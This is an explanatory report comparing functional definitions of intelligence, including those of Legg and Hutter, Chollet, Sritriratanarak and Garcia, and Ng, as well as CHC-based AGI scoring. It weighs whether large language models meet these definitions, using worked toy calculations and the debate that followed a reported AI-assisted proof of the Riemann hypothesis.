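# Functional definitions of intelligence and whether large language models meet them

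## What is a functional definition of intelligence?

A functional definition of intelligence identifies intelligent systems by what they can do, or by the role their inner states play in doing it. It does not require a system to be made of any particular material or to feel anything. Such definitions have mattered more since the development of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and act. An LLM has no brain or body, so a definition that requires either one excludes it without any testing. Under a functional definition, evidence can help determine whether an LLM is intelligent.

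Much of the public disagreement about large language models is over which definition of intelligence to use, although the participants seldom say so. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

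Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, responded to the proof by saying that superintelligence was arriving soon. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, defines superintelligence as AI with intellect beyond human capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Wang's former colleague Yann LeCun joked that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

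This dispute is partly about facts. Marcus stresses that Alpöge steered the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. A model that proved such a theorem from a one-line request would answer that objection. It would do little to answer an earlier one from the physicist Adam Frank (2026). He raised it in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* in October, after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results. Frank calls those results an achievement, without qualification. But mathematics, like chess, runs on formal rules, and Frank thinks that a machine's mastery of formal rules is little evidence of how it would fare in the messy physical world that the other sciences study.

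In *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*, a post from before the proofs of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao grants that AI tools solve a widening range of complex problems and proposes to call this "general cleverness". Tao does not count it as true intelligence because the means may be random, brute force, or tricks traceable to the training data. Tao compares the effect to a magic trick, where awe can fade once one learns how the magician did it. Someone who defines intelligence as success at a wide range of hard problems could agree with Tao about every theorem and every method and still disagree about whether to call the tools intelligent.

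De Toffoli and Duede make a similar argument about the word "proof" in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want to reserve it for arguments that people can share, follow and learn from. One can hold that view and still accept that all of the Lean code is correct.

### Behaviour, organisation and material

A pocket calculator, a person with a pencil and a language model can all answer 85 when given 47 + 38. Whether they did the same thing depends on whether we compare their answers or how they reached them.

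A black-box definition looks only at inputs and outputs. It descends from behaviourism, the doctrine that words such as "thinks" or "believes" refer to behaviour and to dispositions to behave. The person, the calculator and the model do equally well on this one sum, but only the person and the model can also handle it as a story about marbles or explain why one carries the 1. A black-box definition can therefore exclude calculators by requiring competence across a wider range of inputs. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues drew roughly this line in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. In the passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they treat human beings as paradigm cases of general intelligence and deny it to the pocket calculator, however well it calculates.

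Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others developed in the 1960s, goes inside. On this view a mental state is the state it is because of its role: what brings it about, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour it helps to produce. The carry in our sum is a miniature example. The person adds 7 and 8, writes down 5 and keeps a 1 in mind, and that 1 then turns the 7 in the tens column into an 8. A calculator's adding circuit holds a carry too, as a voltage. One is in a brain and the other in silicon, and they play the same role. As for the language model, nobody can tell from the answer alone. It may have some inner state that works as a carry, or reach 85 by a different route, or merely reproduce a line that occurred in its training text. (A carry is of course a long way from intelligence. A functionalist would want a far richer organisation, in which a system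 draws on what it has learned, infers new things from it and brings the results to bear on many different tasks.)

Some definitions of intelligence require a particular material or kind of experience. A definition that requires living tissue excludes both the calculator and the language model. One that requires the felt effort of working something out also excludes the calculator, and it excludes the language model unless the model turns out to have experience. Neither a test score nor a map of the model's inner organisation would by itself show whether the model meets such a definition. This report classes black-box and functionalist definitions as functional, but not definitions based on material or experience.

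The main argument for defining intelligence by behaviour alone is that such a definition can be tested. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, borrow the idea from software engineering, where black-box testers feed a program inputs and check its outputs without seeing the code, so that knowledge of the implementation cannot bias them. They argue that philosophers and psychologists have modelled their definitions on natural creatures, and that these definitions fit machines poorly. A black-box definition also rules out the objection that a machine doesn't think the way humans do. I find this approach attractive, but I am not sure it can be carried out.

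Sritriratanarak and Garcia define reasoning in terms of an "internal world-model". They rank two reasoners by the number of correct causal relationships in each one's model, minus the number of incorrect ones. An outside tester can only estimate these numbers, because the models are internal to the reasoners.

The classic objection to black-box definitions is that a system can produce the right answers by the wrong process. Commenting at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the examples of a large enough lookup table, which stores ready-made answers, and a person secretly using a phone. Suppose our person with the pencil reads 85 off a screen. The answer is correct, and a definition based only on output can't distinguish this from adding. A functionalist can, because nothing in the person performed the function of adding. The objection therefore doesn't refute functionalism. To do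 that, a critic would need a system with all the right inner organisation but no intelligence, which is a much harder case to make.

Maudlin requires that a system produce its outputs in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, but which systems qualify depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. A calculator's method of adding is similar enough if we compare steps such as carrying digits. If we compare neurons, only animals qualify, and the requirement then defines intelligence by what a system is made of.

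Behaviour can also be evidence of intelligence without defining it. Chen and colleagues observe that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they ask that we judge machines the same way. Maudlin replies that this inference always relies on background knowledge, including that the speaker is a human being with a normal brain and no phone. He seems right about the evidence, which means the inference needs more support for a machine, but not that it must fail.

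Consciousness and moral status are separate questions from intelligence. Consciousness concerns whether a system has any experience, and moral status concerns whether its interests count for their own sake. A calculator can do arithmetic that a mouse cannot, but presumably the mouse can suffer and the calculator feels nothing. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like experience, and warns against inferring moral standing from fluent style. The word "sentient" can mislead because most philosophers use it for the capacity to feel, while Sritriratanarak and Garcia apply it to any system whose model of the world includes itself. By their definition, a robot that tracks its own position is sentient to a degree.

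### Turing's replacement

The best-known behavioural test is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing found the terms of the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to work with. He asked instead whether a machine could do well at a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which.

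Turing offered the game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, though people often read his paper as defining intelligence by conversation. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it is so unlike a person. A definition would have to cover that machine too. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the paper after the title. Sritriratanarak and Garcia fault Turing for assuming that skill at conversation implies intelligence, but their criticism therefore applies better to later uses of the test than to his own proposal. It has some force against those later uses, since LLMs now reliably pass short controlled versions of the test, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, and the debate continues.

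### What a language model is

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. During pretraining, developers run the model on trillions of words of text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, to lower the loss. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

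Most current models are transformers, in which each token's internal representation draws on those of other tokens in the sequence. This lets a model link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers next train it on examples of good responses to requests, and then on human rankings of its answers. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral core. Reasoning models go through a further stage in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, often on problems where a program can check the result. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable.

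Finally, developers build software around the model. If the model outputs a request to search a database or run some code, the software carries out the request and feeds the result back as new text. A system that repeats this process to pursue a task over many steps is called an agent. Access to tools can improve performance considerably. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Tools also complicate our example of the sum 47 + 38. If an LLM passes it to a calculator, the whole system adds correctly, but we can't tell from the score whether the model itself can add.

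A large language model that learns by predicting tokens may learn to do more than predict tokens, just as a student who works only for marks may still learn chemistry. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude from how these models learn that predicting tokens is all they do. This conclusion ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system came to do. Finding out what a given model has learned requires studying that model.

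### Performance and competence

Performance is how well a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Buckner treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can undo the inference. Even someone with a strict black-box definition of intelligence needs the distinction, because such a definition covers a system's responses to a whole range of inputs, and any test samples only a few of them.

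A high score can be misleading if the training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. A model trained on enough copies of "47 + 38 = 85" can complete the line without doing the addition. The obvious remedy is to use a sum so long that it has probably never appeared in print. However, contamination is unlikely to explain everything LLMs do. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they also produce text that is not in their training data.

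Shortcuts are harder to spot, because they may work even on entirely new questions. For example, a grammar test might ask for the right verb after "The keys". A system that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "are" and score perfectly, with no grasp of what a subject is. After "The keys to the cabinet", the same system will choose "is". Good test designers look for items where the shortcut and the real rule give different answers. Researchers can also alter the internal state that seems to carry the relevant information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

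We should be equally suspicious of low scores. A model may fail a long sum because the test doesn't let it write out the steps, or because the grading program rejects the format of a correct answer. Even a real mistake on an easy question may be weaker evidence than it seems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* presents general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, which can't be ranked on a single scale. If that is right, a very capable system could still fail at things any child can do, and a brilliant result on an IQ test would not justify assumptions about its other abilities.

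## Is intelligence success at many goals, or speed at learning new skills?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and combined their shared features into a well-known definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into an equation that gives every possible agent a number between 0 and 1, although the ability to achieve many goals in many environments may not fit on a single scale.

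Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence should be measured by how little prior knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at something new, rather than by its success. The disagreement matters for large language models because they are trained on so much text. A model that answers a hard chemistry question has achieved a goal, but whether it has shown intelligence in Chollet's sense depends on how much its training text helped.

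### A score over every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent chooses actions, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, its best policy is to guess one every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins strongly favour heads, it should guess two. The agent doesn't know which coins are in play, so it has to work that out from the results, and an agent that does so sooner earns more. Although the definition measures only success, an agent has to learn in order to succeed in an unfamiliar environment.

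The equation is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance events.
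- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. This length depends on which computer runs the program, so one has to fix a particular computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), with a capital Greek upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weights that favour simple environments reward agents that expect simple patterns, at least on average,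 and Legg and Hutter regard that expectation as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places their verbal definition among the many that tie intelligence to good decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind their mathematical definition.

To see how the weights work, suppose that only two environments exist. One is a switching game, which rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The other is chess. Suppose also that the shortest program for the switching game is 3 bits long and the shortest for chess is 6 bits, though real programs would be much longer. The weights are then 1/8 for the switching game and 1/64 for chess. A chess computer like IBM's Deep Blue earns the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the switching game. A simple learner that records its recent actions and the resulting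 rewards earns 0.8 in the switching game and 0.1 at chess.

- Chess computer: (1/8 × 0) + (1/64 × 1) ≈ 0.016
- Simple learner: (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/64 × 0.1) ≈ 0.102

The simple learner scores more than six times as high, although it is very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise consider the real Deep Blue too narrow and inflexible to have general intelligence.

No algorithm can compute Υ, because none can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no regularities, and nobody can check for every regularity. But if we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define the ideal first and then look for better tests of it. That seems right to me for a definition, though it leaves us still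 needing practical tests.

Legg and Hutter sketch a test in which the tester generates programs at random, runs an agent in the environments they describe, and weights its rewards by program length. To avoid the problem with K, the tester could use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test already used such a measure for letter puzzles. In one item, the test-taker must work out what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two series alternate. A language model could take such a test without modification. Legg and Hutter object that the C-test requires only predictions, when an intelligent agent should also be able to act on its environment and learn from what happens.

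It is also unclear how people would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than we do. This would not refute the definition, but it means that a language model could outscore a person on it without settling most of the public argument about these models.

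### The reference machine

The toy ranking depends on the program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. On a machine with the rules of chess built into its basic instructions, chess might take 3 bits and the switching game 6. The chess computer would then score 1/8, or 0.125, and the simple learner would score (1/64 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.1) = 0.025. By this measure, the chess computer would be five times as intelligent as the learner, although neither agent has changed.

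This problem can usually be ignored in other uses of K, because changing machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long. But Υ has K in an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. The environments with the shortest programs also have most of the weight, and a fixed number of bits changes the length of those programs by the largest proportion.

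Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be large without this restriction. For any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum.

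Someone who wants to favour a particular agent can design an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent acts exactly as the favoured one would, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment outweighs nearly all others. The same method can give a good agent a low score. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine, but Leike and Hutter construct another machine on which it scores almost nothing because its first action leads to permanent zero reward.

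We have no agreed test for whether a reference machine is natural, and so no agreed way to rule these machines out as contrived, though Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. We could require that a short program on some trusted computer be able to simulate the machine, but then we have to choose the trusted computer. The result undermines the claim that the intelligence test is "universal", because somebody has to decide which environments matter most, and choosing a reference machine makes that decision in a way that is hard to see. I don't think the result shows that a sensible version of the test would rank idleness first.

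### Skill and what it cost

Chollet explicitly chooses to focus on tasks that matter to human beings. He doubts that any intelligence, including ours, is universal. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map by eye, but when researchers ask them for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can learn to swim, climb and play basketball, none of which drove the evolution of the human body, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated scope of tasks, and he thinks human tasks are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully.

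Chollet's main objection to measuring skill is that developers who know a task in advance can write the solution into the system or train it on unlimited examples. The system's performance then doesn't show how it would cope with a different task. So Chollet separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which has the skill and does the task. He defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided the skills are valuable and the tasks involve uncertainty and adaptation. Priors are whatever the system knows before it starts to practise.

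The formula for a system's intelligence over a scope of tasks is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (priors + experience)]

Here θ is the level of skill and ω is the value we place on reaching that level at the task. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and P(C) is its probability. The sum Σ runs over all such curricula, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill gets a lower score. GD stands for generalisation difficulty.

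To put numbers on the remaining terms, Chollet takes the shortest program that performs the task well enough and expresses everything as a fraction of its length:

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers, counted only where it is new to the system. A slow learner has to take in the same useful information several times, so its total can exceed what the task required.
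- Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing if one had the initial system and the shortest program that gets every practice case right.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a learner that sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that the shortest rule leaves out. When the shortest rule also works on new points, generalisation difficulty is zero, and the learner gets no credit for doing the task.

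Now suppose that two systems learn a new card game, and that the shortest good program for playing it is 100 bits long. The designers of the first system, the veteran, have already coded 70 of those bits. It learns slowly, and takes in 80 bits' worth of useful information from practice before it has acquired the 30 it lacks. The newcomer starts with 10 bits and gets 90 from practice. Given the initial system and the shortest program that fits the practice hands, 15 bits of a good solution would still be missing for the veteran and 50 for the newcomer. Setting the value of the task to 1 and assuming a single curriculum, we get:

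| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.09 |
| Newcomer | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.50 / 1.0 = 0.40 |

The veteran plays better but is, by this measure, less than a quarter as intelligent. Their skill levels are close, which matters because Chollet thinks comparisons of efficiency mean little between systems that end up at very different levels. Prior knowledge lowers the veteran's score twice, because it adds to the denominator and reduces the generalisation difficulty in the numerator. A system that started with the whole solution would score zero, however well it played. This fits how we usually think of instinct, since we don't usually credit a spider with intelligence for its first web.

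Legg and Hutter would give such a system full credit for the game, and this is where the two definitions mainly disagree. They disagree less about speed than the usual contrast suggests, because a slow learner loses reward while it is learning and so scores lower on Legg and Hutter's measure. Neither definition requires a system to use computing power efficiently. Legg and Hutter remark that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller, and Chollet mentions energy and computation only as possible additions to his formula.

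When Chollet's formula is applied to a language model, it is unclear whether to score the model or the procedure that trained it. In one of his examples, the procedure that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only its skill program. By analogy, a finished language model would be a product of intelligence, and any score would apply to its training procedure. But a finished model can also learn to solve a new kind of puzzle from a few worked examples in its prompt. If we score that ability, the model is the intelligent system, the examples are its experience, and its weights hold its priors.

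Under this second definition, a huge training set doesn't necessarily lower a model's score much, because priors include only information relevant to the task. Having read many cookbooks would barely lower a model's score on a logic puzzle, but having read thousands of similar puzzles may lower it a lot. To tell how much of the training data is relevant, an evaluator has to know what it contains, and developers often don't publish that. The formula also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so any actual score would be an approximation. The choice of reference machine affects this score less than it affects Υ, because the formula uses program lengths in ratios rather than as exponents.

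Chollet proposes to control the priors by limiting the test to knowledge that humans seem to have from birth: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. The test would exclude language and learned symbols such as arrows. He built the puzzles of his ARC benchmark on this principle. Excluding language is a severe restriction for a language model, which learned nearly everything through it.

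*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself claims no more than this. He says that many definitions may be valid and offers his as a useful guide for research. A person who has stopped learning new skills but still solves difficult problems using an old one is hard to describe as unintelligent, yet Chollet's formula gives little basis for calling that person intelligent.

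### Learning, knowledge and reasoning

Sritriratanarak and Garcia, whose case for black-box definitions came up earlier, try to cover both learning and its results. They define intelligence as a combination of at least the abilities to learn, store knowledge and reason. Knowledge is information about the world, including what causes what. A system learns if new information or repeated experience improves its knowledge or reasoning without damaging unrelated abilities. By their definition, a neural network has stopped learning if it can get better at recognising cats only by getting worse at recognising dogs.

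They divide reasoning into causal prediction, which they call logical reasoning, and planning. Causal prediction means working out what state will follow from a given state of the world and an action. Planning means finding actions that lead from the present state to a desired one in reasonable time. The time limit is necessary because a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by trying everything. If the plan fails because the system had a false belief about the world, they count that as a failure of knowledge, not reasoning.

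Their equation adds these up. In words, it is:

I = α × (quality of knowledge) + β × (quality of plan) / (γ × planning time) + δ × (gain in knowledge) + ε × (gain in planning) + ζ × (gain in speed)

The Greek letters are weights that the evaluator chooses, and the three gains are improvements that come with new data. Quality of knowledge depends on the distance between the system's model of the world and the real world, and quality of plan depends on the distance between the desired outcome and the one the plan produces. The equation turns each distance *d* into a score of 1/(1 + *d*), so a perfect match scores 1 and a distance of 4 scores 0.2. Causal prediction enters the equation only through the quality of the world model.

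The planning term is flawed because it can score a fast, bad plan above a slower, perfect one. With β and γ set to 1, a planner that thinks for 2 seconds and reaches its goal exactly scores 1/2 = 0.5, while one that answers in 0.1 seconds and ends up at a distance of 4 from the goal scores 0.2/0.1 = 2. Even a terrible plan has a quality above zero, so a system could raise its score without limit just by guessing faster. Elsewhere in the paper, Sritriratanarak and Garcia call for a weighted sum of accuracy and speed, which could avoid this problem, but their equation divides plan quality by planning time.

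Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that language models are "partially intelligent", which they don't find paradoxical because they treat intelligence as a matter of degree. The models have some knowledge of the world, or at least of the world of language. They plan in the sense of producing outputs that meet the requirements of a prompt, and they can learn new concepts for at least a short time.

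The verdict is probably right by their definition, but it doesn't tell us much. They count any system with at least one of the three abilities as partly intelligent, so even an electronic encyclopedia would qualify, because it stores knowledge. It would be more useful to know how much of each ability a model has, but they admit that they have no way to measure the terms of their equation. They suspect that an absolute test of intelligence is impossible, because a tester can judge a system's knowledge and plans only against the tester's own.

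### Prediction, adaptation and imitation

In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that prediction is fundamental to intelligence, to brains and even to life. This definition favours language models, whose pretraining consists of predicting text. If a model gives high probabilities to the correct next tokens in a passage it has never seen, that is direct evidence of intelligence under this definition.

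The idea of testing intelligence this way is older than today's models. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Matt Mahoney to replace the Turing test with text compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because text it predicted takes few bits to record. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while Legg and Hutter put human performance at about 1 bit. To close the gap, a program would have to pick up grammar, facts and the direction of an argument as well as letter frequencies.

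Legg and Hutter also point out a problem with this view. A young child knows a great deal about how to deal with the world, but that knowledge would be of little use for compressing an encyclopedia. Prediction is also not enough for action. A model could forecast every move in a chess match between two grandmasters and still be unable to choose a move in a position that neither would have reached. Agüera y Arcas's idea is broader than text compression, so an advocate could reply that a good enough predictor would also predict the results of its own possible actions and choose among them. That is a reasonable answer, but choosing requires goals, which are a large part of Legg and Hutter's definition.

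Antipov (2026), in *А ИИ вообще разумен?*, reported in November that five scientists could not agree on what to count as intelligence. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, described it in *Undark* magazine in September in terms of learning and adapting. Her view is close to Chollet's, but it doesn't adjust for how much a system already knew or how many examples it needed, so a system that adapts after ten thousand examples can still count as intelligent. A language model that changes its approach after a user corrects it would seem to qualify, at least within that conversation. Whether this is enough depends on how long one thinks an adaptation has to last.

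Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, drops the requirement to learn and defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more of them. Formally, a set of judges scores every original and every generated item between 0 and 1. A rule then combines each judge's scores for the originals into one number and those for the generated items into another. The system is "ε-intelligent" with respect to that concept if no judge's two numbers differ by more than a small tolerance, ε. In one of his examples, ChatGPT is intelligent with respect to the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli if people can't reliably tell its imitations from real Ghibli images.

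Ng answers Chollet with a thought experiment in which a language model reliably solves some class of problems, and then its weights are fixed and its output is made fully deterministic. The model can no longer learn, but it solves the problems as well as before, and Ng sees no reason to stop calling it intelligent. He treats speed of learning as a separate dimension, so a system can be highly intelligent and a poor learner. That seems to describe fairly the ageing expert whom Chollet's formula does not account for.

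Ng's definition is far too broad. He accepts that a simple program for solving calculus problems is extremely intelligent within calculus, that systems can qualify by memorising, and that a species that reproduces itself counts too. Under the formal version, even a photocopier that returns exact copies of the examples passes with a difference of zero, since no judge could score a copy differently from its original. Requiring the new examples to differ from the old ones in some important way could fix this, but we would then need to specify how different they must be. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is an attempt to do that.

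### What would count as evidence in a language model

Williams reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a result that rates very differently under these definitions. Under Legg and Hutter's equation, it is a success in one very complicated environment and adds almost nothing to the total. Under Ng's definition, it is an excellent result, since a correct proof is a genuine example of a proof. It is harder to rate under Chollet's formula. The training text contained no proof to copy, which suggests high generalisation difficulty. But it contained much relevant mathematics, which counts as priors, and the months of guidance from Alpöge that Marcus stresses count as experience.

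If we could test a system in every environment, the choice between success and speed of learning would matter less. Leike and Hutter prove that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the top score by storing what the best agent would do for long enough, but the table would be absurdly large. Any system of a feasible size would have to learn to do well. Actual tests cover a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, and a system can do well on those through preparation instead of learning. Legg and Hutter's disregard for a system's history therefore makes sense for someone who only wants the tasks done, but someone who wants to know how a model will handle a problem unlike the ones it trained on has good reason to ask, as Chollet does, where its skill came from.

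| Definition | What it requires | Evidence in a language model | Does training history count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Success at goals across all computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | High rewards in a large and varied sample of interactive tasks | No |
| Chollet | New skills from little prior knowledge and practice | Mastery of unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, where the training data gave little help | Yes, so far as it was relevant to the task |
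| Sritriratanarak and Garcia | Learning, knowledge and reasoning, each in some degree | Accurate causal predictions, fast and effective plans, and improvement with new data | Only as a source of knowledge, with no penalty for its size |
| Agüera y Arcas | Prediction | High probabilities for what actually comes next in new material | No, provided that the material is really new |
| Anandkumar | Learning and adapting | Better performance after new information or a change in the task | Only to check that the change in behaviour is new |
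| Ng | New examples of a given concept | Outputs that capable judges cannot tell from real examples | No, and memorised outputs can qualify |

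## Can intelligence be defined as a profile of human abilities?

Psychologists built intelligence tests long before they agreed on what intelligence was. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that measurable intelligence must at first mean "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test" (quoted in Brock 2026, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). Psychologists had reason to think the tests measured more than this circular-sounding definition suggests, because people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on very different kinds.

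Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. The table below uses invented but realistic correlations between four tests taken by a large group of adults. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that neither score helps predict the other.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
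| Mental rotation | 0.56 | 0.49 | |
| Repeating digits | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

We can reproduce all six correlations by giving each test one number and multiplying the numbers for each pair. The numbers are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 each for arithmetic and mental rotation, and 0.6 for repeating digits, so the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each number, called a loading, is the test's correlation with a single unobserved quantity, the general factor or *g*. The squared loadings average about 0.5, so *g* accounts for about half of the variation in these scores. Real human data are similar. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's test scores at 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share of the variation at 40 to 50%.

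None of this proves that people have a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that scores could instead correlate because different tests draw on some of the same small processes. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Psychologists broadly accept that the pattern exists but still argue about whether the capacity does.

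The general factor also doesn't fully explain how test scores correlate. Two verbal tests, for example, usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* predict, so psychologists add narrower factors beneath it. Decades of this work led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three levels. The top level is *g*, and the bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a page for a shape. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the sixteen broad abilities in one version of the middle level. They include reasoning about new problems, general and specialised knowledge, short-term and long-term memory, mathematics, literacy, vision, hearing and several kinds of speed, but also smell, touch and control of the body.

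### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this theory. It proposes that an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, who, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, denied that AGI had arrived.

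"A Definition of AGI" leaves out smell, touch and movement, splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and weights the resulting ten abilities at 10% each. A system that passes every test scores 100%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
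| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
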